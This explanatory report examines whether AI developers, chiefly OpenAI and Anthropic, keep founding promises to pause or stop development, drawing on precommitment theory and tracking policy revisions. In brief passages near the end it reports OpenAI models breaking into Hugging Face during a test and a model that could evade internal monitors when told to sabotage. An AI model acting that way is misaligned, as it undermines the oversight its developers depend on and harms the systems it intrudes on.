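# Whether AI companies founded to build only if it is safe keep their promise to stop

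## What is a conditional mission, and why is it hard to keep?

A conditional mission is a founding purpose that allows an organisation to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) only while a stated safety condition holds. Several well-known AI developers began with one or wrote one down in their early years. Their founders thought that machines that could outdo people at most work could bring great benefits but also do catastrophic harm. They chose to build the machines themselves, and promised to stop, wait or help somebody else if they could not do it safely.

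OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, pledged in its 2018 Charter to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious rival that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, the maker of Claude, in 2021. In 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. Both companies have since taken on large investors, many customers and thousands of staff. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

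A conditional mission includes a stopping condition, meaning the stated circumstances in which the organisation will halt, delay or give up its own development. A company can value safety and spend heavily on it without naming any such circumstances. It can also keep a promise to publish test results by publishing an alarming result and then continuing development. Limits on use, such as a ban on designing weapons with a model, restrict customers but let the developer keep building. *Institutional commitments and democracy* (Sánchez-Cuenca, 1997) draws the same distinction for governments, which restrain shopkeepers when they write Sunday closing into the constitution but restrain themselves when they write in a ban on subsidies to state firms.

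### The six parts of a promise to stop

Here is a short promise by an invented laboratory:

> If a model we are training can break into guarded computer networks without human help, we will stop training it until our safeguards block such attacks. We will treat a model as having this ability if it breaks into three of the ten practice networks that an outside firm sets up each month. Our safety director decides whether to stop. The board may change this promise by a two-thirds vote after ninety days' public notice. If we break the promise by continuing to train, we will pay $50 million to a named charity.

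It has six parts, and a real promise can be strong in some and empty in others.

1. The trigger is the circumstance that sets the promise off. Here it is the ability to break into guarded networks unaided.
2. The test is the way anyone finds out that the trigger has come: three practice networks out of ten.
3. The action is what the organisation must then do. The laboratory must stop training that model, though it may go on selling older ones.
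4. The decider is the person or body with the power to declare the trigger met. The safety director has that power, and presumably also has a boss.
5. The amendment rule fixes who can change the promise, by what vote and how fast.
6. The cost of breaking is whatever the organisation loses if it carries on regardless: the $50 million, plus any staff, customers and good name that go with it.

Anthropic calls promises of this general kind "if-then commitments". Under such a commitment, if a model reaches a specified dangerous capability, specified safeguards must be in place before work continues.

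A condition for stopping can easily be met without anyone agreeing that it has been. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, which still supplies much of the theory of commitment, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) described this problem in threats between rivals. If the limit isn't defined objectively, he observed, both sides will want to avoid the unpleasant consequence when the time comes, and they will find that nobody has quite crossed the limit. He advised attaching the penalty to something visible, even if it is a little arbitrary, such as carrying a weapon instead of using it. Three networks out of ten is arbitrary in this way. Real tests have been harder to define. After more than two years with its policy, Anthropic (2026) reported in *Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0* that capability levels fixed in advance were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated".

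The action needs equal care, because "stopping" can mean either a training halt, which stops the making of a stronger model, or a release delay, which only keeps a finished model from customers. During a release delay, the developer can still use its new model in its own research and start training the next one, so a few months' wait may lose it some sales but no ground to rivals. During a training halt, it loses ground every week that rivals carry on. A training halt also protects against more, since a release delay doesn't help if thieves copy the model or if it does damage while its makers are testing it. Anthropic's 2023 promise was to halt training. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

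A commitment can fail through amendment. Sánchez-Cuenca describes how the United States Congress passed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act in 1985 to force itself to balance the budget by 1991, with automatic cuts if it overspent. Congress exempted important programmes, loosened the schedule in 1987 and repealed the law in 1990. The deficit in 1991 was $265 billion. The loopholes did harm, but the greater weakness was that Congress could repeal the law by the same kind of vote that had passed it.

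### Three meanings of survival

Someone who asks whether a founding promise has survived may be asking whether its wording remains, whether it still binds the organisation, or whether the organisation acts on it when its condition is met.

Suppose the invented laboratory keeps its promise on its website for ten years, but in the sixth year the board adds "where competitive conditions allow". Nearly all the original wording remains, but the managers may now train whenever they judge that conditions do not allow a halt, so the promise no longer binds them. Commitments can also be binding to different degrees. Germany's Basic Law forbids any change to certain of its articles, but Sánchez-Cuenca points out that legislators could amend the article that contains the prohibition.

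The sense of keeping a conditional mission that matters most for safety is whether the company acts on its words, and outsiders can observe this least often. Until the conditions for stopping are met, a sincere company and an insincere one with the same policy behave alike, so an unbroken record proves little if those conditions have not yet been met.

### Precommitment and time inconsistency

A promise to stop is an attempt at precommitment, which means acting now to make it harder or less attractive to choose differently later. In the standard example, from the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and plug their own ears.

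The philosopher Jon Elster has written two books around that scene. In *Ulysses Revisited*, Elster (2000) writes that people bind themselves to guard against passion, changes in their preferences and time inconsistency. They do this by removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, making it available only after a delay, or keeping themselves from learning that it exists. In his first book, in 1979, Elster had insisted that the binding act must start some process in the outside world, so a private resolution to be firm did not count. By that standard, a policy that a company's managers can rewrite at any time is closer to a private resolution than to a binding act.

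Schelling was interested in how binding yourself affects other people. Suppose a buyer thinks a house is worth $20,000 but would like to pay $16,000. The seller knows this and holds out for more. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him, so the seller has to believe he won't go above $16,000. The buyer gains by giving up the choice to pay more. But Schelling adds that the seller can pay the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, and this matters for any company pledge backed by money. The invented laboratory might likewise offer its charity $5 million to waive the $50 million.

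The same essay describes the "right" to be sued as a legal privilege, because a firm that nobody can sue cannot make a promise that others will rely on. If no donor, employee or member of the public can enforce a founding pledge, the pledge depends on the company's reputation. Reputation works only if outsiders can see both what the company promised and what it did.

A plan is time-inconsistent if it is best for the planner when made but no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates this with a flood plain where society is best off if nobody builds. If people knew that the government would never pay for dams, they would stay away. But they know that once houses are standing, it will make sense for the government to protect them. So they build, and army engineers then build dams and levees. The government does what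 is best given the situation at each step, yet ends up with the outcome it wanted to avoid.

Their algebra shows where the trouble enters. Let π₁ and π₂ be a government's policies in two periods, and x₁ and x₂ what people decide to do in each. S measures how well things turn out. People choose x₁ with an eye to the policy they expect later, so x₁ depends on π₂; X₁ and X₂ denote these responses. A government that waits until the second period to choose π₂ will pick the value at which

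(∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

A government that could fix the whole plan at the start would include a further term:

(∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ + (∂X₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)] = 0.

The extra term is the value of what people do in the first period because they expect a certain policy in the second. By the second period they have already done it, so the term drops out. Similarly, engineers join an AI laboratory and donors fund it in the first year partly because they expect the founders to stop if things turn dangerous. By the fifth year the laboratory already has the engineers and the money, so it has received much of the benefit of the promise, and only the losses from keeping it remain.

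This argument holds even if the founders do not become greedy. Kydland and Prescott assume a planner whose goals never change and who looks far ahead. They write that the case against leaving such planners free to choose is "not that they are stupid or evil".

A company also differs from Ulysses because its founders' stopping condition binds future directors, investors and employees, who may not share the worry that led to it. Elster came to think this difference between binding oneself and binding others was important. He had once treated constitutions as societies binding themselves, but Elster (2000), in *Preface and Acknowledgments*, credits a friend's objection with changing his mind: "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." He thought this too stark, but nearer the truth than his old view.

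### A worked example

The figures below are invented. They show what a six-month training halt would cost a laboratory when it is young and after it has grown, and what it would lose by breaking its promise to halt.

| Millions of dollars (invented) | Young laboratory | After growth |
|---|---|---|
| Sales lost to rivals | 0 | 1,100 |
| Idle computers and salaries | 10 | 500 |
| Research ground lost | 5 | 400 |
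| **Cost of halting** | **15** | **2,000** |
| Donors or customers who leave | 20 | 100 |
| Staff who resign in protest | 15 | 200 |
| **Cost of breaking the promise** | **35** | **300** |

The young laboratory saves $20 million by keeping its promise to stop, but once it has grown, it saves $1.7 billion by breaking that promise. By then its reputation is worth far more and breaking the promise costs more than eight times as much, but halting costs more than a hundred times as much.

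The figures omit the harm that a halt might prevent. A laboratory that cares about this harm may halt even at a loss. At the start, it could keep its promise without placing any value on preventing the harm, but after growing, it would have to value preventing it at more than $1.7 billion. The same people could therefore keep the promise at the start and break it later, even if they cared about the harm just as much.

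A vague test makes the promise even harder to keep. If the wording is so loose that only two in five donors and staff would recognise a breach, the young laboratory's expected loss from breaking its promise falls from $35 million to $14 million. That is less than the $15 million cost of halting, so even the founders have a reason to carry on.

One of three remedies is to raise the cost of breaking the promise. The $50 million forfeit in the invented promise would have more than doubled the penalty when the laboratory was young. After the laboratory has grown, the forfeit raises the penalty only from $300 million to $350 million, while halting would cost $2,000 million. A forfeit set as a share of revenue would grow with the company.

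Another option is to lower the cost of halting. Long contracts might keep customers through the pause and cut lost sales to $50 million, and renting out the idle computers might cut their cost to $100 million. The halt would still cost $550 million, $400 million of it from falling behind in research. If rivals paused too, that loss would vanish and the total would fall to $150 million, less than the cost of a breach. This is why a company might prefer a competitor-contingent commitment, a promise that applies only if rivals are behind or are doing the same. But the promise lapses when rivals press on, which is when the temptation to continue is greatest.

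The remaining remedy is to give the decision to someone who would not personally gain or lose either the $2,000 million or the $300 million. In Schelling's example, a motorist's insurance company can threaten to go to court more believably than the motorist can, because it has a reputation to protect in later cases. The difficulty, which Sánchez-Cuenca identifies, is that an outside decider under the AI company's tight control will do what the company would have done anyway, while one free of that control may use the power in ways the company never intended. Congress found a middle course in 1934, when it handed tariff negotiations to the President but allowed him to cut tariffs by no more than half, and only for three years at a time. A trust that could order a halt but had no other power over the business would be comparable.

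All three remedies are easiest to adopt early, when there is little to lose. Sánchez-Cuenca, following the political scientist Adam Przeworski, points out that Ulysses chose his ropes before he heard the Sirens, whereas most governments have been under pressure for years, and the pressures that make a commitment necessary also shape it. A grown AI company is more like such a government, but its position is not hopeless. Sánchez-Cuenca also cites English kings who knew from experience that they would seize money in wartime, and who could bind themselves against it during peace.

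### Learning or erosion?

But the later decision-maker may sometimes be the one to trust. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks his students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. Ulysses might be shouting new orders from the mast because he has seen a reef.

Schelling (1980) tells a story from his boyhood that has the same ambiguity. Impressed by a film about an Antarctic expedition, he resolved to toughen himself by sleeping with one blanket too few. He was warm when he made the decision. When he woke in the night, he cursed his earlier self but was too cold to get up and fetch the blanket. One can admire his resolve, but he made the decision without knowing how cold it would be, and by the time he woke he knew.

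AI developers, too, learn things after they write their rules. When Anthropic wrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its voluntary policy on catastrophic risk, in September 2023, language models were essentially chat programs. By February 2026 they could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks by themselves. A rule written for the earlier systems might fit the later ones badly, and keeping it out of pride would not make anyone safer.

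The trouble is that erosion comes with the same explanation. Anyone who backs down from a commitment, Schelling noted, needs an excuse, preferably a "rationalized reinterpretation of the original commitment". Since a company would describe its change as learning in either case, its own description is weak evidence. Better evidence comes from the following:

- The new fact. Learning rests on something new about the danger, the test or the safeguards. A discovery that stopping would be expensive is about price.
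- The timing. A revision made well before the trigger comes near deserves more trust than one made when the promise is about to bite.
- The replacement. If the old safeguard was badly designed, there should be another in its place against the same danger, and it should be at least as hard to evade.
- The direction. Honest learning should sometimes lead to stricter terms. A string of revisions that all loosen the promise suggests mission drift, a gradual move away from the founding purpose.
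- The approver. Consent means more from people who gain nothing by the change and who followed the amendment rule already in force.

Anthropic had mixed reasons for its 2026 policy revision. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes a commitment to pause in the old policy, and Anthropic gave several reasons for restructuring it. One was that its tests were ambiguous, which is something the company learned about testing. Another, which it gave to Business Insider according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, was "heightened competition". That mostly affects how much the company would lose by pausing. The company also said that some safeguards were beyond any one firm. By its own account it had expected this from the start, and what was new was that governments had not stepped in to help. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote more bluntly in *Anthropic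 Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that requirements "got changed somewhat when inconvenient".

A waiting period helps separate the two, because a good reason for a change is usually still good months later. Kydland and Prescott proposed that Congress set simple economic rules, so that everyone could see any departure from them. New rules would take effect only after two years, with exceptions for emergencies. Two years is a long time in AI, where Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect less than three years after version 1.0. The ninety days in the invented promise would be more practical and would still give staff and outsiders time to object.

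### The founding conditions

Real founders have set conditions in quite different forms. OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015, according to its letter defending its restructuring (OpenAI, 2025), and it published its Charter three years later. Anthropic made its promise to pause two years after it was founded. The table also includes the Singularity Institute, a research charity that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded; DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014; and Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever started with two partners.

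| Organisation | Founding year | Original condition |
|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute | 2000 | Build self-improving AI only on a design that keeps it friendly to people (adopted soon after the founding) |
| DeepMind | 2010 | An ethics board and no military use, as terms of the 2014 sale to Google |
| OpenAI | 2015 | Stop competing with, and assist, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building highly capable general AI first (2018) |
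| Anthropic | 2021 | Pause training of stronger models if safeguards fall behind (2023) |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | Advance AI's abilities quickly, but keep safety ahead of them |

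## What became of OpenAI's promise to stop competing and help a rival?

OpenAI made its promise in its 2018 Charter, a page-long statement of principles. It worried that the last stage of building artificial general intelligence (AGI) could become a race that left no time for safety precautions. So it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

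Unlike most commitments that depend on what competitors do, OpenAI's promise takes effect when a careful rival pulls ahead. This suited an organisation that cared more about the outcome than about who produced it. OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build safe AGI.

### What the clause leaves open

Of the six parts of a promise to stop, the clause has a trigger, an action and the beginnings of a test. It lacks a designated decision-maker, a rule for amending it and a consequence for breaking it.

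The promise applies only if a rival has the right values, takes safety seriously, is close to AGI, and is on course to get there before OpenAI. Of these terms, the Charter defines only AGI, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Even this definition is hard to apply, because OpenAI did not specify whether physical work counts, or whether "most" refers to jobs, tasks or wages.

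The suggested test is whether a rival has a better-than-even chance of reaching AGI within two years, and nobody can measure that probability directly. If one forecaster gives a rival a 2% chance of reaching AGI in any given month and another gives it 4%, their two-year estimates are 38% and 62%. They disagree about whether the test is met, and it is hard to imagine what evidence would settle the disagreement in time. The test also works badly when there are several rivals. If three careful rivals each have an independent 30% chance of reaching AGI within two years, there is a 66% chance that at least one succeeds. But OpenAI would not owe help to any of them, because none has a better-than-even chance on its own.

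The promise is also vague about what OpenAI would do. To stop competing, it could halt all training, withdraw its products, or just give up trying to be first. It could assist the rival with money, computers, staff or advice. The rival would have to accept the help, and competition authorities might object to an agreement between two of the largest firms in the market.

The biggest gap is that the Charter names nobody to judge a rival's values or estimate its odds of success. That leaves the job to OpenAI's own leaders, who would have to declare a competitor both trustworthy and ahead of them. Schelling's warning about undefined limits applies here. If the leaders ignored the clause, they would risk little beyond OpenAI's reputation.

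Some of this looseness was reasonable in 2018, because OpenAI could not know who the rival would be and a rigid rule might have forced it to help the wrong one. But OpenAI could still have named a person or committee to review the question every year.

### The mission in the tax filings

OpenAI's nonprofit also has to describe its mission in a yearly tax return, and the American tax authority can use the description to judge whether the nonprofit still deserves its tax exemption. The programmer Simon Willison collected these descriptions in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (2026), which is the source for the changes below.

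| Tax year | Mission statement |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Advance digital intelligence to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return"; help the world build safe AI; share plans openly |
| 2018 | Drops the open sharing of plans |
| 2020 | Shortens "humanity as a whole" to "humanity" |
| 2021 | OpenAI will itself build general-purpose AI, and will develop and responsibly deploy safe AI |
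| 2022 | Adds "safely" before "benefits humanity" |
| 2023 | No change |
| 2024 | Replaces the whole text with one sentence: ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity |

The word "safely" appeared in only two of OpenAI's filings, although the company had mentioned safe AI in some form since 2016. Gioino (2026) reported in Fortune that the word's removal had raised concern that OpenAI would put less weight on safety as it pursued profit.

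The deletion is weaker evidence about the promise to stop than it appears, because none of the earlier versions specified when OpenAI would halt. The 2024 sentence also closely matches the mission statement in the 2018 Charter, a few lines above the promise to help a rival. In one respect it fits that promise better than the text it replaced. From 2021 to 2023 the stated mission was to build general-purpose AI, which OpenAI could hardly do if it stopped competing, but the 2024 mission could be met by another laboratory building an AGI that benefits everyone. The removal of the words about financial return may matter more, because OpenAI had used them to claim that it was free of that pressure.

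### The principles of April 2026

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published a new set of five principles in April 2026: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability (Altman, 2026, *Our principles*). The promise to help a rival is not among them.

The passage closest to the Charter clause comes under resilience. Altman expects periods in which OpenAI will have to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems "before proceeding further with our work". This is broader than the Charter clause in one way, because it could lead to a pause when no rival is ahead. Otherwise it is much weaker, because Altman only describes what he expects and doesn't specify what would trigger a pause, what test would apply or who would decide. OpenAI would also resume building after the pause, whereas under the Charter it would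 have left the lead to a rival.

Digital Today, a South Korean news site, correctly reported that the language about ceasing to compete was absent from Altman's new document. But the document does not repeal or mention the Charter, and OpenAI's website still carried the full Charter, including the clause, on 24 June 2026. The omission therefore does not show that OpenAI deleted the promise, although many reports said it had.

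The company now seems to work from the newer list. In a public policy agenda of 3 June 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the five principles guide its work. It then had two published sets of principles, one with the promise and one without, and had not explained in either which takes priority. It would be hard to argue from these pages that the promise still bound anyone. Altman had committed in April to being open about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", and explaining what had happened to the Charter's best-known promise would have been a good start.

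Euronews (2026) noted that OpenAI was putting less emphasis on AGI, though the term remains in the company's mission statement. If OpenAI stops treating AGI as a definite goal, it will become harder to establish that a rival is about to reach it, which is the condition that triggers the promise.

### Has a rival met the conditions?

Anthropic, with its Responsible Scaling Policy, is the obvious candidate for such a rival. In March 2025 it told the White House that it expected "powerful AI", with the intellectual abilities of Nobel prizewinners in most disciplines, by late 2026 or early 2027. Anthropic therefore presumably thought it more likely than not that such AI would arrive within two years. Anthropic is also not far behind OpenAI. Digital Today described the two companies as intense competitors and mentioned an assessment that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in value, though a high valuation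 is only indirect evidence that a company is close to AGI.

OpenAI could answer that Anthropic is not ahead. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it called the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed. If the two companies are level, Anthropic is not about to build AGI before OpenAI does, and the clause has no rule for a tie. OpenAI could add that Anthropic's forecast was about intellectual brilliance, while the Charter's definition of AGI covers most paid work, which might take longer to achieve. It could also question whether Anthropic still counts as safety-conscious after dropping its pledge to pause, though OpenAI might not meet such a strict standard either.

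The condition about two-year odds is probably the easiest one to argue has been met, and the requirement that the rival get there first is the easiest to dispute. Outsiders cannot show that OpenAI has broken the promise, and OpenAI cannot show that it has kept it unless it publishes its own estimate of how close its rivals are.

Its leaders may now also object to the promised action itself. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman wrote that commercial competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". On that view, two leading laboratories joining forces could be dangerous even if both were careful. The objection has some weight because OpenAI also promised in the Charter to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power". This is a reason to withdraw or rewrite the clause openly.

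### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI much more capable than themselves. OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured to date to this work, over four years. The pledge would have used scarce computers for safety work instead of stronger models, though it did not commit OpenAI to stop building them. Because the pledge gave a specific figure, an auditor could have checked whether OpenAI kept it.

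The pledge covered only a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured "to date" in 2023, so if OpenAI's total grew tenfold in four years, the team's share would fall to 2%. The team seems not to have received even the amount pledged. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that the team never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for more. Leike resigned that month and wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then dissolved the team. The company had not published figures on the team's computer use, so outsiders had to rely on accounts from current and former staff.

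According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, an October 2026 review by critics of the company, OpenAI dissolved four safety-focused teams in about two years, starting with Superalignment. The last on the list is the Preparedness team, which tested models for catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported that team's closure in July 2026, but OpenAI responded that the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

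### The stopping rules in the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's most detailed rules for stopping are in its Preparedness Framework, which covers testing models for severe risks and the safeguards those risks require. Unlike the Charter clause, these rules depend mainly on what OpenAI's own models can do.

Under its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical, both with and without safeguards. It would release a model only if the risk with safeguards was medium or below, and develop it further only if that risk was high or below. Work that made a model safer could continue during a halt. OpenAI called pausing a "last resort (but potentially necessary)". It replaced this first version with its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in April 2025.

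| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; model autonomy | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons; AI self-improvement |
| When development stops | The risk is still critical with safeguards in place | The model's ability is Critical and OpenAI has not yet specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |
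| When release waits | The risk is still high or critical with safeguards in place | The model's ability is High or Critical and safeguards do not "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate; the board may reverse the decision | OpenAI's leadership; a board committee oversees it |
| If a rival is careless | No provision | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards, on conditions |

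Both versions do require a halt to training, and the 2025 wording, "halt further development", is blunter. It is less clear when the halt ends. Read literally, the wording would let OpenAI resume once it had specified adequate safeguards, before building them. But the same document also requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, so the more natural reading is that OpenAI must build them before it resumes.

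OpenAI's revisions lowered the trigger for hacking and raised the one for AI research. In 2023 a model reached the critical level for hacking if it could find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects". The 2025 version requires this only for "many hardened real-world critical systems", which a model will reach sooner. For AI research, the 2023 version treated fully autonomous research as critical and gave the example of a model that finds and confirms a way to halve the computing needed for a given result. In 2025 the trigger became either a superhuman research agent or a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A halt that waited for the sustained improvement would begin only after months of very fast progress. OpenAI also removed a model's ability to copy itself and survive unaided from the categories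 that can stop development, saying its account of that threat was not yet mature.

In both versions, the company makes the decision itself. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI's own leaders and specialists makes recommendations, which management may reject. The 2023 version also explicitly allowed management to act without the group. It let the board overrule management, a month after the board had dismissed Altman and he had returned.

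OpenAI added the provision on rivals in 2025. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of danger. The reasoning is that one company's caution achieves less once a rival's system already poses the same danger. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These limits are sensible, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met them. In 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful rival that was ahead, whereas the 2025 provision lets it relax its requirements in response to a careless one.

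### The first Critical model

OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the Framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but it did not do so in time. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, which was still in development. Eleven days later it promised to revise the Framework, and on 1 September it rated Astra Critical under the 2025 thresholds. It was still directing readers to its announcement of that version, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

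On 7 August, OpenAI paused the Astra work that fell short of new security controls but let other development of the model continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the Framework.

The clearest training halt followed an accident, before any formal rating had stopped training. In July, other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. The accident also exposed a weakness in rules that depend on estimates of ability. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging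 Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it gave Astra the Critical rating and announced that the safeguards were already good enough for release. The confirmed rating therefore never caused a separate halt. This may be how the policy should work, since OpenAI had begun strengthening its safeguards as soon as it suspected the danger. But OpenAI itself set the threshold, ran the main tests and judged the safeguards sufficient.

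OpenAI's evidence on Astra's safety was mixed. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in one set of tests that tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the previous model. But when OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, its *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that the model could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors if testers instructed it to carry out sabotage. A stricter judge of this evidence might have delayed the release until the monitors improved.

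That month, Altman told the United Nations Security Council that companies should not train models without a strong case that people will stay in control of them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). This condition would cover every model, not only those that reach a Critical threshold. The Framework under which OpenAI had released Astra three weeks earlier contained no such general rule. Altman also said that OpenAI had slowed down unilaterally before and would do so again.

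## What became of Anthropic's promise not to train without adequate safeguards?

Seven people left OpenAI to found Anthropic because they wanted a company that gave safety clearer priority, according to Huamani's *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). One of them, the chief executive Dario Amodei, had co-led the team behind OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3. Some early supporters understood that the new company would build strong models to study them but would not advance the frontier of AI ability. Others deny that the founders ever promised this.

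The written record contains a weaker commitment. In a March 2023 statement of its core views on AI safety, Anthropic wrote that it generally did not publish its research on making models more capable, to avoid speeding up progress. A company can follow that rule while training the strongest model in the world. Six months later, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic wrote that its goal was "not to prohibit development of these models" but to make them safe to use.

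Amodei's later account could explain both memories. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that a careful company has more influence on its rivals when it leads them, but that leading also speeds up the field, and that Anthropic had spent six years trying to balance the two. Someone who heard mostly about the danger of speeding up the field could have taken that as a promise. Little more can be settled, because nobody wrote down a trigger or a test. The RSP is easier to check because Anthropic published every version of it.

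### The promise of 2023

The first RSP sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. Level 2 covered the models of the day. Level 3 covered any model that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive unaided. Anthropic set the threshold for the second danger at success on half of a listed set of tasks.

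Each level required Anthropic to have containment measures in place before training such a model and deployment measures before releasing it. Whenever Anthropic could build a model but could not yet meet these requirements, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". Elsewhere in the document, it promised to pause training before a model became too capable for its containment measures, so it could not use the "and/or" to keep training and delay only deployment. It also counted better algorithms as scaling, so it could not avoid a pause by training more efficiently.

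Two other provisions made the promise harder to evade. Anthropic committed to writing the tests for level 4 before it trained its first level 3 model, so that it would never be writing them for a model it already had. It also stated in a footnote that it would not be acceptable for its models to pose a catastrophic risk just because other companies' models did.

In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic called its commitment to pause perhaps the most notable aspect of its RSP.

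### From version 1.0 to version 3.4

Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP) eight times in under three years. The table is based on the change log in version 3.4 (2026).

| Version | In force from | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Pause training or delay release when safeguards lag |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Keeps the promise but loosens the tests |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Drops the duty to define the next level's tests in advance |
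| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Drops protection against more kinds of insider from level 3 security |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Drops the promise to pause regardless of what rivals do |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Redefines the threshold for automated AI research; notes that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
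| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Redefines the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Raises the threshold for automated AI research; lets fewer staff see unredacted risk reports |

In October 2024, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still described itself on its first page as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. But Anthropic changed how it would judge whether a model was dangerous. Instead of relying on tests fixed in advance, its staff would argue that a model was sufficiently far from the danger threshold. Anthropic explained that fixed tests might miss new dangers or be needlessly strict, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. It also doubled the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six, and dropped a requirement that tests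 give warning while a model was still a factor of six in scale below the danger threshold.

At the same time Anthropic admitted to several lapses in the first year. It finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, such as having it reason step by step, and in one field the tests were not designed to provide the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged the risk minimal in every case, and the lapses do look small. But it responded by allowing more time for tests and dropping the requirement for a margin. It argued that rushed tests are worse and that nobody yet knew how to calculate such a margin with confidence. Both points are fair, but they also show that Anthropic promised more precision in 2023 than it could deliver.

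The 2024 revision was stricter about deciding when a model needed more safeguards. As version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) spells out, if staff could not show that a model fell safely short of a threshold, the company would treat the model as having crossed it. The same document was less strict about what to do if the level 3 safeguards were not ready. Anthropic would act promptly to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime, which allowed temporary fixes where the 2023 text had called for a pause.

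In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its commitment to write each level's tests before building models at the level below, arguing that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards, and it still committed to describing the safeguards for any threshold before training a model that reached it. Anthropic then entered level 3 with level 4 still largely undefined, as the change allowed. Eleven months after the change, it cited the difficulty of meeting the higher levels as a reason for restructuring the policy, while conceding that it had never properly defined them.

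### Dropping insiders from the security standard

Level 3 security is meant to stop thieves from copying a model. Until May 2025, Anthropic explicitly excluded from this requirement only highly sophisticated insiders working under a foreign state's control. Version 2.2 of its policy excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. The change is small enough to test against the criteria for distinguishing learning from erosion of the promise.

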